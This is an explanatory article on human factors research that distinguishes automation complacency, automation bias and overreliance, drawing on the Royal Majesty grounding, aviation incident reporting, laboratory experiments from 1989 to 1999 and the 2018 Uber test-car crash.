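# Automation bias, automation complacency and overreliance: what the terms mean and how they differ

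## What do automation bias, automation complacency and overreliance mean?

Automation complacency, automation bias and overreliance are terms from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. They describe three ways people go wrong when a machine does part of their job. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than a stated standard requires, so that the person misses its failures or catches them late. Automation bias means using a system's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing other available information. Overreliance means relying on a system more than its reliability in the situation warrants. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995 provides examples of all three.

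### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers believed they were in the Boston traffic lanes, some 17 miles away. The grounding injured nobody but cost about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

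About 52 minutes after departure, the cable between the GPS receiver and its antenna came apart. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point and the ship's heading and speed, without correcting for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second, then displayed "DR" and "SOL" (for a position solution no longer available) in small type beside the coordinates. The autopilot steered by those coordinates, and its makers had not programmed it to detect the change. An east-northeasterly wind and the sea pushed the ship steadily off its track.

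The officers plotted their position every hour, but took the coordinates from the GPS. The radar map on the main console drew its position from the same receiver, so chart, map and GPS always agreed. An alarm would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. But the GPS and the autopilot were now both calculating position from the same compass and speed log, so the alarm stayed silent. According to Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, the error grew by about half a mile an hour.

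A separate radio navigation receiver, the Loran-C, stood next to the GPS and showed the true position when the ship grounded. The second officer said he did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found that their positions differed by about a mile. That is hard to reconcile with Degani's figure, which puts the ship 14 miles off its route by 17:00. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C had malfunctioned, and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

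As the ship approached land at about 18:45, the chief officer picked up a radar echo where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. Glare on the water kept him from seeing it, and he later explained that with the GPS and the radar map he had not needed to confirm it. The second officer, who relieved him at 20:00, never found the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

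The NTSB found that the officers' monitoring of the GPS was deficient throughout the voyage, and that the chief officer and the second officer had shown "decisionmaking bias toward the automated map display". Its statement of probable cause listed the watch officers' overreliance on the bridge's automated features, the cruise line's poor training, the bridge system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had.

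These findings differ in kind. Deficient monitoring concerns what the officers failed to watch, in this case two groups of letters on a screen that they read every hour. Researchers would call this complacency, a label with its own history in accident reports, and the NTSB cited a 1993 paper on "automation-induced complacency" at this point in its analysis. Decision bias concerns how an officer got from evidence to a conclusion. The chief officer could not identify an echo by eye, so he relied on the map to identify it. This is automation bias, an idea that psychologists were developing in the same decade. Overreliance is a judgment that the officers relied on the system more than they should have. It does not describe how they monitored or reasoned, and it requires a view of how much reliance would have been right.

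### Basic concepts

In this literature, automation means any machine that does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. The Royal Majesty's officers used it in two ways. While the autopilot steered, they exercised supervisory control, which means watching a machine run a process and stepping in when needed. At other times they used decision aids, which alert a person to a condition or recommend a judgement but leave the decision to the person. The position alarm was a decision aid, and the radar map served as one when the chief officer used it to identify a buoy. One officer could do both kinds of work in a single watch, which is part of why investigators find the terms hard to keep apart outside the laboratory.

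Reliability is how often a system performs correctly under given conditions. The Royal Majesty's GPS had a good record over three and a half years, and the NTSB thought this record might have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source. The officers knew that the ship's superstructure sometimes blocked the satellite signal, but when that happened, the radar map jumped about and the alarm sounded. The broken cable produced neither sign. Although the GPS was reliable over the long run, its reliability on this voyage was poor and getting worse, and nothing on the main console showed this.

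Trust and reliance are also different things. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will do what one needs of it. Reliance is a behaviour: acting on the system's output, or leaving a task to it. The officers' testimony suggested that they thought the GPS superior to the other position instruments, which is trust; they plotted from it alone, which is reliance. The two usually travel together but need not. Someone late for a train may follow a route planner she doubts because she has no time to look at a map, and someone who thinks well of his car's cruise control may leave it off because he enjoys driving. An observer who sees only the behaviour cannot read the attitude off it. (Researchers speak of calibration when they ask how well a person's trust matches what the system can do.)

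Verification means checking a system's output against independent information before accepting it. The crew of the Royal Majesty conscientiously plotted the ship's position every hour, but this verified nothing because they copied the positions from the GPS. The radar echo was independent of the GPS, as Degani points out, but it came from an unidentified buoy, so it could confirm the map only for someone who had already decided which buoy it was.

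People who do not verify can make two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a writer types "form" for "from" and sends the letter uncorrected because the spelling checker underlined nothing. A commission error is acting on an alert or recommendation that is wrong, as when a driver follows the satellite navigation into a street despite a no-entry sign at the corner. Both kinds occurred on the bridge. The officers assumed that the GPS was working properly because the position alarm was silent, and the chief officer accepted the buoy shown on the map.

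Omission errors don't always come from complacency, nor commission errors from automation bias, because the same error can have several causes. The writer may have reread the letter carefully and still missed "form". Applying any of the three terms therefore requires evidence beyond the error itself.

| Term | Kind of claim | Typical task | What must be shown before the term applies |
|---|---|---|---|
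| Automation complacency | Behaviour | Supervisory control, such as watching an autopilot | The person monitored less than a stated standard requires, and so missed a failure or caught it late |
| Automation bias | Decision process | Judging or choosing with a decision aid | Other information was available, and the person let the aid's output replace seeking or weighing it |
| Overreliance | Evaluation | Any task in which a person can rely on a system or not | How reliable the system was in the situation, and that the person relied on it more than this warrants |

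The requirements in the last column are harder to meet than they look. To call the chief officer's mistake automation bias, one has to believe that he would not have made it without the map. If he had expected the entrance buoy at that hour for some other reason and mistaken the first echo for it, that would have been an ordinary misidentification. An experimenter can compare how people handle the same problem with and without the aid, but an accident investigator has only one crew and one voyage and must argue from testimony. Here the testimony is fairly good, because the officer himself gave the displays as his reason.

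The term "complacency" is hard to apply here for a different reason. The officers read the GPS every hour. If that was often enough and they still overlooked the small letters, the problem may have been how the screen displayed them more than how much the officers monitored it.

### Too little or too much, by which standard?

Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, made this case for the crew. They retold the voyage from the bridge, asking at each step why an action made sense to the people who took it, and they distinguished data that hindsight shows were available from data that a person could observe at the time. The letters "DR" and "SOL" were about one-sixth the size of the position digits, on a small screen behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. The digits looked the same after the switch as before, so an officer who came to the chart table for a position still found one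 displayed. Comparing the GPS with the Loran-C was not trivial either, since it meant judging a distance from two sets of coordinates without plotting them. In response to the charge that the crew relied too heavily on the alarm, Lützhöft and Dekker asked why anyone installs a warning system if relying on it is a mistake.

They also found that the instruction to cross-check positions appeared in the international convention on watchkeeping and in the autopilot's manual, but not in the captain's bridge procedures or the company's circular on officers' duties. An officer who failed to cross-check therefore fell short of only some of the written standards that applied to him. The NTSB based its standard on general seamanship, which cautions against relying on any single source of position, especially when a ship approaches land.

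Lützhöft and Dekker have the stronger case about the chirp and the small letters, and the NTSB largely agreed with them. It also criticised the size of the characters, the remote position of the receiver and the installer's failure to connect a louder external alarm. Lützhöft and Dekker's defence of the officers is weaker for the last hours of the voyage. The master's standing orders required the second officer to report that he had failed to sight a buoy, so he broke one of the ship's own rules. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to him, reporting the buoy may have meant reporting that the ship had reached the place where the buoy should be. That may well be how he saw it, but explaining why an action made sense is compatible with finding that it was not good enough. The two accounts disagree less about what the officers did than about the standard for judging it.

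A standard of this kind is a normative benchmark, the right level of monitoring or verification with which an observer can compare behaviour. It might come from a written procedure, the habits of competent colleagues, or a calculation that weighs the time and effort of checking against the probability and severity of a failure. These can give different answers for the same person on the same night. More checking is not always better, because officers have other work and every look at the GPS takes time away from the window. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation contrasts misuse with the opposite failing, disuse, in which people neglect or underuse a system, commonly because it has given too many false alarms. A benchmark must therefore allow an observer to identify too little reliance as well as too much.

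### One phenomenon or several?

In the same review, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, "which can result in failures of monitoring or decision biases". On this wording, overreliance can cause the lapses that other writers call complacency and automation bias. But if overreliance is a judgement about how someone behaved, it cannot also be the cause of that behaviour. To be a cause, it has to mean something else, such as a settled habit of leaving things to the machine, and a researcher would then have to measure that habit separately from its results.

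The Royal Majesty case can be read in more than one way. Years of good service from the automation may have led the officers to stop paying attention to anything except the automated displays, in which case missing the letters and ignoring the lights were the same lapse at different times. Or these may have been separate failings, since nobody noticed the letters, whereas the second officer received the lookouts' reports and did nothing with them. The NTSB's explanations give some support to the second reading, though they were made after the event and cover only one crew. It linked the missed letters to passive monitoring and the lack of a loud alarm, and the navigational decisions to a vivid and convincing map.

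The answer affects whether an alarm would help. A loud, continuous alarm would probably have led the crew to notice the unread letters within an hour of leaving Bermuda. It is much less clear how an alarm would help an officer who goes on believing the map after hearing a lookout report lights that should not be there.

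## How did complacency go from an accident report label to a laboratory measure?

Aviation safety specialists blamed incidents on complacency for years before anyone measured it. They used the word for a pilot's state of mind, which they inferred from what had gone wrong. Psychologists began testing the idea in the 1980s, and a 1993 experiment gave other researchers a way to measure it. The word is still used in both the older and newer senses.

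### A category for incident reports

In April 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from anyone who had seen or taken part in something that threatened flight safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, encouraged reporting by waiving some penalties. Analysts at the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) removed reporters' names, then summarised and classified the reports. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) covers the first three months, when 1,464 reports arrived. About 62% came from pilots and other aircrew and 34% from air traffic control staff. Many of those who had made a mistake also analysed why they had made it.

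The programme's staff worried about automation from the start. Billings and colleagues wrote that its spread had created human factors problems that people might not yet fully understand, and they promised to study them. In one of their examples, which resembles the Royal Majesty's broken cable, radar data processing at the Miami control centre failed for five minutes. The indicator that should have announced a frozen display also failed, so controllers were looking at a screen that seemed normal. Another example came from an airline pilot whose ground proximity alarm went off during an approach, so loudly that the crew could not hear each other's callouts. He added that a few malfunctions are enough to make a pilot doubt such a system. Both are complaints about equipment rather than anyone's attitude.

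Complacency, by contrast, is a judgment about the person. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the standard review of the field, Parasuraman and Manzey credit Billings and colleagues with the definition that later researchers adopted. Gawron repeats it in nearly the same words in *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), defining complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption ...". This definition combines a feeling, a belief and a lapse in behaviour, and "may" leaves it unclear whether the lapse has to follow. An analyst reading a pilot's account can't observe any of the three. She has only a record of the event and the pilot's description of his state of mind, written after he knew how the flight had turned out.

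The definition also doesn't mention automation. "System state" could refer to an autopilot or to a fuel cap that a pilot assumes somebody has closed. People in aviation used "complacency" just as broadly. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reported one airline's director of flight operations as saying that the safest crew was a younger pilot at the controls with a senior one supervising, an arrangement thought less likely to lead to complacency. His reasoning did not involve automation. ARGUS's *ASOS Research Brief* (2023) describes a sample of 50 ASRS reports that cited complacency, very few of which mentioned automation as a factor. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with a category that was not specific to automation.

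### Wiener's question

Earl Wiener, a leading researcher on cockpit automation, questioned the term in a 1981 conference paper, *Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?* He reported a survey of 100 experienced airline captains, more than half of whom named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. The survey is good evidence of what captains believed but weak evidence of what causes accidents, because the captains knew no more than investigators did about the state of mind of crews who crashed.

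Wiener defined complacency as a psychological state marked by "a low index of suspicion". *Complacency*, an article from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes him as saying that it comes from "the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience, training and knowledge. If he is right, an airline cannot cure complacency with more training of the same kind. The label also becomes easy to apply after the event, because an investigator can blame a novice crew's mistake on inexperience and the same mistake by a veteran crew on complacency, without knowing what would have happened with a different crew.

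Wiener therefore called for experiments. Incident reports come only from flights on which something went wrong, or nearly did. They leave out equally relaxed crews who landed without trouble, so they cannot show that relaxed crews miss more problems. In a laboratory, researchers can make an automated system fail on purpose, count how many people notice, and compare the results across conditions.

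### A test that found little

Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone, of the FAA's medical research institute in Oklahoma City, were already working on the problem. In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's) on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task* (1982), they compared controllers with other people in what they described as an exploratory study of complacency. Their better-known experiment followed seven years later. The FAA was planning computers that would warn controllers of developing problems and suggest solutions, and some people feared that controllers who relied on these computers would become worse at noticing computer failures.

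Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task*, had participants watch a simulated radar display for two hours and look for aircraft on conflicting paths. Some had an aid that announced potential conflicts. The aid failed twice, once early in the session and once late. Participants with the aid responded more slowly than those without it to the early failure, but not to the late one. If complacency grows as people get used to a machine that works, the delay should have appeared at the late failure instead. The study produced no reliable evidence of complacency.

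The experiment may have found no complacency because the participants had only one task. The aid saved them effort, but they had nothing else to use it on, so they could keep watching the screen. A pilot who leaves the engines to an automatic monitor still has to fly the aircraft and answer the radio. With only two failures per person, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect.

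### The 1993 experiment

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, psychologists at the Catholic University of America in Washington, reported two experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). The 40 participants used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions.

In the main experiment, participants had three tasks at once. They kept a drifting marker on target and managed the fuel supply, both by hand, and they monitored the engine gauges. An automatic routine was supposed to find and deal with engine malfunctions. When it missed one, the participant had to notice the abnormal reading and correct it. In this experiment, an "automation failure" is a malfunction that the routine missed.

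Parasuraman and colleagues set the routine to catch either 88% or 56% of malfunctions. The rate stayed constant for some participants and alternated every ten minutes for others. Participants whose automation varied detected 82% of its failures, compared with 33% for those whose automation stayed constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes under automation.

The varying routine caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, as did the two constant versions taken together, leaving about 28 in every 100 for the human in both cases. If each group's detection rate was the same at both levels of reliability, people with varying automation would catch about 23 of those 28, and people with constant automation about 9. Person and machine together would then miss about 5 malfunctions in 100 with varying automation and about 19 with constant automation.

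Excessive trust in the machine is too simple an explanation for the constant group's result. The 33% includes people whose routine missed more than four in ten malfunctions throughout, and it is hard to see why they would have been self-satisfied about it. Steady performance seems to have mattered, whether or not it was good. One plausible reason is that people have repeated cause to look back at the gauges when a routine's behaviour keeps changing, but can settle into a fixed pattern of looking when it stays the same.

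In the other experiment, participants monitored the gauges without also having to steer or manage fuel. They detected nearly all the failures, and it made no difference whether the automation was constant or varying.

Because of this result, the researchers attributed the misses to attention that had moved to other tasks, not to passivity. People who have grown passive or bored should do no better, and might well do worse, when the experimenter takes away most of their work, but these participants did much better. The result also rules out a defence like the one Lützhöft and Dekker offered for the Royal Majesty's officers, that the warning letters were too small and too badly placed to notice. Participants could see these failures well when they had nothing else to do. With three tasks to perform, they appear to have shifted their eyes and thoughts from the automated task to the two manual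 ones.

A study of real incidents had similar results. According to Gawron, Jones and Endsley (1996) examined 143 ASRS incidents from 1986 to 1992 to find how crews had lost track of their situation. The main problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Overreliance on automation was a separate, less common category. Gawron's example is the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, in which the crew were busy with a landing gear light and did not notice that the aircraft had begun to descend.

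The 1993 experiment measured what people detected, not where they looked, so the shift of attention is an inference, and eye-movement studies came only later. The experiment also did not establish how often someone with three tasks should check a gauge, and critics have since argued that it can be right to check a reliable system only rarely. The comparison with varying automation partly addresses this issue. People in that group had the same three tasks and detected 82% of failures, so workload alone did not force the constant group down to 33%.

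### What was left of the definition

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found no agreed definition of complacency, but earlier definitions shared three features. A person is monitoring an automated system, they monitor it less than some standard or optimum requires, and performance visibly suffers as a result, usually because they miss a failure or react to it late.

This list no longer includes self-satisfaction or any other feeling. A nervous trainee who neglects the engine gauges because fuel is running low therefore counts as complacent if her monitoring falls below the standard and she misses a failure, while a smug captain who keeps scanning his instruments does not. Many readers will find this use of the word odd, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh may have too, since they put "complacency" in quotation marks in their title.

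Some definitions depart from the three features. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) describes automation complacency as an operator no longer applying the "appropriate" supervision and monitoring, which keeps the idea of a standard. But it also treats the term as interchangeable with automation overconfidence, which makes attitude part of the meaning again. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, one of whom worked on the 1993 study, leave out both the standard and the attitude. In an experiment with 120 non-pilots, they define automation-induced complacency as "inability to detect an automation malfunction".

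That definition has two problems. "Inability" doesn't fit the 1993 results, because people detected nearly all the malfunctions when they had no other tasks. And if complacency means missing malfunctions, it cannot explain why people miss them. The term's best-known critics had criticized it for this second problem.

### The folk-model dispute

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, two specialists in human error, argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that complacency is a folk model, an explanation that describes no mechanism but convinces people because its words are familiar from daily life. In their view, saying that a pilot missed a warning because he was complacent is like saying that a patient cannot sleep because he has insomnia.

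They complained that people who define complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things that can be measured. They also argued that the explanation is very hard to prove wrong, since any missed signal confirms it, and that researchers apply it to situations that have little in common with the ones they have studied.

SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, reports that the use of the term is "sometimes disputed". One complaint concerns the terms substituted for it, which include overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness. Looking for self-satisfaction in an air traffic controller's behaviour is no more convincing than looking for complacency. Similar substitutions appear in the research literature. In Gawron's short review, complacency is self-satisfaction in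 the ASRS definition, too much reliance and confidence according to an aerospace journalist, and "human over-trust in computers" according to Kaber and Endsley. Under the distinctions set out earlier, the first is a feeling about oneself, the second mixes behaviour with attitude, and the third is an attitude towards a machine.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), defending a family of concepts in which complacency fell under trust. They argued that a concept's everyday origin does not matter if researchers can measure the concept separately from the outcome it is meant to explain and use it to make predictions that might fail. They held that a large body of experiments had done this. They also argued that such concepts are useful for diagnosis, because a crew with too much to do needs a different remedy from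 a crew that trusts a faulty machine.

The reply is right that complacency is falsifiable, at least in the laboratory work. Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency and did not find it, which could not have happened if every result confirmed the idea. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh then added the condition that people must have competing tasks. They tested this condition by running the experiment with and without those tasks, which answers the possible objection that they added it only to rescue the idea. They could predict from it which group would miss the failures and, as expected, the effect disappeared without the competing tasks.

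The complaint about relabelling is fair for the ASRS category and for most uses in accident reports, where nobody measures the supposed state separately from the mistake. It is less fair for the 1993 study, which identified conditions that cause the misses, but it is fair whenever a researcher counts missed failures and then says that complacency caused them. Avoiding this problem requires a measure of monitoring that is separate from detection, which is one reason the later eye-movement studies matter.

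The complaint about overgeneralising is the hardest to answer. Parasuraman and his colleagues could say that automation with constant reliability lowered detection because they had groups to compare, which an accident investigator never has. The experiments show that people with other work to do often neglect this kind of automation. Complacency is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about the crew in an accident, but the investigator still needs evidence of how they were monitoring.

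Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens successfully defended a finding, but they did less to show that "complacency" was a good name for it. The 1993 results can be described completely in terms of attention and workload, without saying that anyone was satisfied, and the word's everyday meaning still suggests fault. In a passage that Aerossurance reproduces, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

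### How investigators use the term

The older meaning is still common in accident and incident work. NASA ASRS says in its newsletter that it receives numerous reports that suggest complacency was a significant factor, across many aviation jobs and in both routine and complex work. Classification schemes encourage this usage. Aerossurance relays a complaint that one widely used scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, lists complacency among "adverse mental states" without defining it. SKYbrary defines it as self-satisfaction with one's own performance together with unawareness of danger, which is close to what NASA's analysts meant in the 1970s.

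Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses since 2005 in which trains hit or nearly hit people working on the track. Aerossurance reports that its most common classification was "complacency and over familiarity", which it applied to 75% of the cases. One of the recent near misses happened near Doncaster on 14 May 2015. The team had already walked back from the work site once with trains running, without incident, so they did it again after lunch. They all agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. They had no automated system to monitor, so this was not automation complacency as the 2010 review uses the term.

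Aerossurance says "complacency" may have been a convenient label in those figures, and a category that fits three cases in four does little to distinguish one from another. The investigators considered a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a human factors consultant, to drop the word and ask instead whether people saw the risk and, if so, whether they accepted it. They examined ten recent near misses and judged that better risk perception might have prevented five. Their recommendation to Network Rail, which runs the track, was easier to act on than advice to be less complacent. It was to review how the company develops risk perception in those who lead work on the track, and how well it prepares other staff to challenge unsafe decisions.

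Some investigators have also come to use complacency in its laboratory sense. In March 2018 a self-driving test car that Uber was developing struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and the system, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), named her failure to monitor as the probable cause and used the term automation complacency for the wider problem. The situation was similar to that of 1993, in that a machine handled one task while the person attended to something else, though in 1993 the other tasks, steering and managing fuel, were part of the assigned work. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate measures against operator complacency as a contributing factor. It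 thus treated complacency as something employers should expect and plan for when people supervise automation, while still holding that the operator should have been watching.

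## Where did the idea of automation bias come from?

Complacency research began with studies of people who watch a machine and miss its failures. By the early 1990s, cockpits also had machines that gave advice. A pilot who watched the display closely and understood its messages could still make a bad decision by following one that was wrong. Psychologists studying such mistakes introduced the term "automation bias", and from the start they also used it for failures to notice events.

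### Checklists and flight plans

In the late 1980s, US investigators cited pilots' improper use of checklists in several accidents. Electronic checklists that keep track of skipped items looked like a remedy, but Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, cautioned that they might solve some problems and create others. They gave pilots in a flight simulator an engine emergency in which the automated system indicated severe damage to one engine while the traditional instruments pointed to the other. Of the pilots with an electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one.

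Some pilots chose the wrong engine even without electronic advice, so the emergency was difficult in itself. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a third of the wrong shutdowns in the electronic group would have happened anyway, but the errors alone would not show which ones. Simulator studies with working pilots also tend to be small, so the size of the gap between the groups is uncertain.

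Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied a slower decision, how to change a flight's route. They compared planning aids that left more or less of the work to the pilot. Pilots whose aid proposed a complete route spent less time working out alternatives. The engine study had compared what pilots finally did, and this one suggested that advice also changes how people reach a decision.

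### A definition from the psychology of judgement

Kathleen Mosier, who had led the checklist study, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, gave the standard definition in *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996). They used the term "automation bias" to mean using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

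A heuristic is a rule of thumb for making a judgement from part of the available information. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made the study of heuristics famous in the 1970s, gave the example of judging distance by how sharp an object looks. The rule mostly works because nearer objects usually look sharper, but it leads people to overestimate distances in haze. Psychologists call this a bias because the errors run in one direction and come from a rule that is otherwise useful. People can use an automated cue as a heuristic too. A pilot who shuts down whichever engine the computer indicates will usually be right, but will predictably shut down the wrong one whenever the computer is wrong.

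In the 1996 definition, "vigilant" means something close to "diligent". A vigilant person looks for the relevant information, including anything that might count against the first answer, and weighs it before acting. In the engine emergency, a vigilant pilot would read the gauges for both engines, notice that they contradicted the message, and work out which to believe. Vigilance has a different meaning in monitoring research, where it means staying alert for rare signals during a long watch.

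Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, later described a large part of this work as seeking coherence. A pilot does this by checking that engine readings, flight modes and navigation displays agree with each other and with what the situation should produce. In one of her examples, the crew of an Airbus that crashed near Strasbourg apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but had the aircraft in a mode where the setting "-33" produced a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. To notice the mistake, they would have had to compare the number with the mode.

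This helps to explain why Mosier and Skitka borrowed from research on judgement. Monitoring research can explain why a person misses a signal, but it is less useful for explaining why someone who has seen the message and could check the gauges acts on the message anyway. Judgement research already had an account of people who settle for one convenient cue. It also explained why good automation could cause problems, since people learn to use a rule of thumb because it is usually right.

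Researchers also borrowed remedies from psychology. Psychologists had found that people often take more care over a judgement when they expect to have to justify it. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) therefore tried making people accountable for their use of automation, and called this a "debiasing" intervention.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review lists three possible causes of automation bias. People tend to decide in whatever way takes the least mental effort. They may think the machine is better at analysis than they are. They may also do less when they share a task with a machine, as people often do with a colleague. Only the first cause is about heuristics in the strict sense; the others draw on separate research into authority and shared responsibility.

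### The 1999 experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing the same task with and without a decision aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates worked through eight trials of a simple flight simulation, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. They had ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it returned to normal.

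Half of the participants had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and gave directives for responding. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong directive for another six. The experimenters warned these participants that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Events | Number | Average with the aid | Average without the aid |
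|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| Aid gave no alert | 6 | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 3.92 directives followed | No directives to follow |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

When the aid gave no alert, participants who had it missed about 41% of events, while those without it missed about 3% of the same events. Having the aid therefore made people miss many events that were otherwise easy to catch.

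This part of the experiment closely resembles the 1993 complacency study, but Skitka and her colleagues called the result automation bias. Skitka denied that it came from "a general tendency toward complacency", but she meant laxness that people would show with or without automation, which isn't what the 1993 study claimed. She also called the result a vigilance decrement, although the comparison of two groups did not show that detection fell as the session went on.

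The commission errors were closer to the original idea. On average, participants followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65%. Only one person followed none, and 23% followed all six. Participants had learned, for instance, to press a reset button when three gauges went red together, and had done so correctly many times. Yet they would press a different button if the aid told them to, even though the gauges that contradicted it were on the same screen.

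This figure has no true comparison group, because people without an aid have no directives to follow. There is still good reason to call these responses mistakes, since the participants knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

Whether the aid did harm overall depends on which events are counted. Skitka's NASA report shows that the aided group did better over all 100 events. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the events the aid missed. The averages are consistent only if the unaided group received full marks for the six events with wrong directives, perhaps because that group had no directives to follow. If so, the totals slightly understate the benefit of the aid.

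The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, and people using it scored 88.7. They did little better than the aid would have done alone, because the errors they caught barely outnumbered the correct directives they failed to carry out. The score also weights every event equally, although in an aircraft one wrong engine shutdown could matter more than many missed reporting points.

The results give mixed support to the proposed causes. Participants did not overrate the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. The aid also did not seem to save them effort. They found the session as difficult as the unaided group did, reported trying as hard, and steered no better. But people who thought the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong directives, as did people who said it let them off-load responsibility, with fairly strong correlations of 0.59 and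 0.66. Participants answered these questions after the session, however, and an hour of following the aid's recommendations may well have led them to conclude that it was in charge.

The participants in the experiment were students earning course credit who had done only two five-minute practice trials. They had no professional habit of cross-checking and risked nothing by pressing the wrong button. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) still presented the experiment as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design.

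### Pilots who remembered what was not there

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had already studied the question in professionals. They gave pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials, simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Requiring some pilots to account for their performance made no significant difference. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other cues more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) describes a similar pattern in students and commercial pilots.

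More checking went with greater accuracy in these studies, as the 1996 definition predicts. It is less clear that accountability caused the checking or the accuracy. Pilots who are careful by nature may both check more and feel more responsible, and the researchers' attempt to impose accountability on the pilots had not improved performance.

The 1998 study also found that pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" cues that had not been present but that they would have expected to see. After a false engine fire warning, for example, a pilot might recall other signs of fire. The warning may have distorted his judgement of what he was seeing at the time, or he may have misremembered later, filling in the missing evidence when he had to explain himself. An interview after the flight cannot easily separate the two.

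In either case, a pilot's statement that he checked the other instruments is weak evidence that he did. An admission that he did not check, like that of the Royal Majesty's chief officer, is easier to believe, because these false memories would lead someone to say that he had checked.

### A shortcut, a disposition or an error?

The researchers who introduced the term "automation bias" used it in three ways. In the 1996 definition, it is a mental shortcut that a person uses when making a decision. In the abstract of the 1998 study, it "refers to omission and commission errors" that result from the shortcut. In her report to NASA, Skitka also treated it as a tendency that might be stronger in some people than in others, and she gave participants personality tests to look for it.

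The difference matters because errors and shortcuts can occur without each other. Suppose a pilot reads the gauges, notices that they contradict the computer, and decides after some thought that a gauge has failed. If he is wrong, he has made a commission error without taking the shortcut. Another pilot who follows the computer's correct recommendation without looking at the gauges has taken the shortcut but made no error. A count of errors would include only the first pilot. Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about relabelling also applies to "automation bias" if the term means only the errors.

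Skitka recognised part of this problem. She asked to what extent automation bias "is in fact, a bias", and saw at least three possible explanations for the commission errors in the flight simulation. Participants might not have looked at the gauges, or might have looked but given them too little weight because the other source was a computer. They might also have preferred acting to doing nothing, since the aid always recommended an action and the gauges often indicated that none was needed.

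She tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer recommended shutting down the first engine, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. The students made 18 choices, each time knowing the reliability of both sources and the distance to the nearest airport. On a scale from -1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. Most followed whichever source was more reliable.

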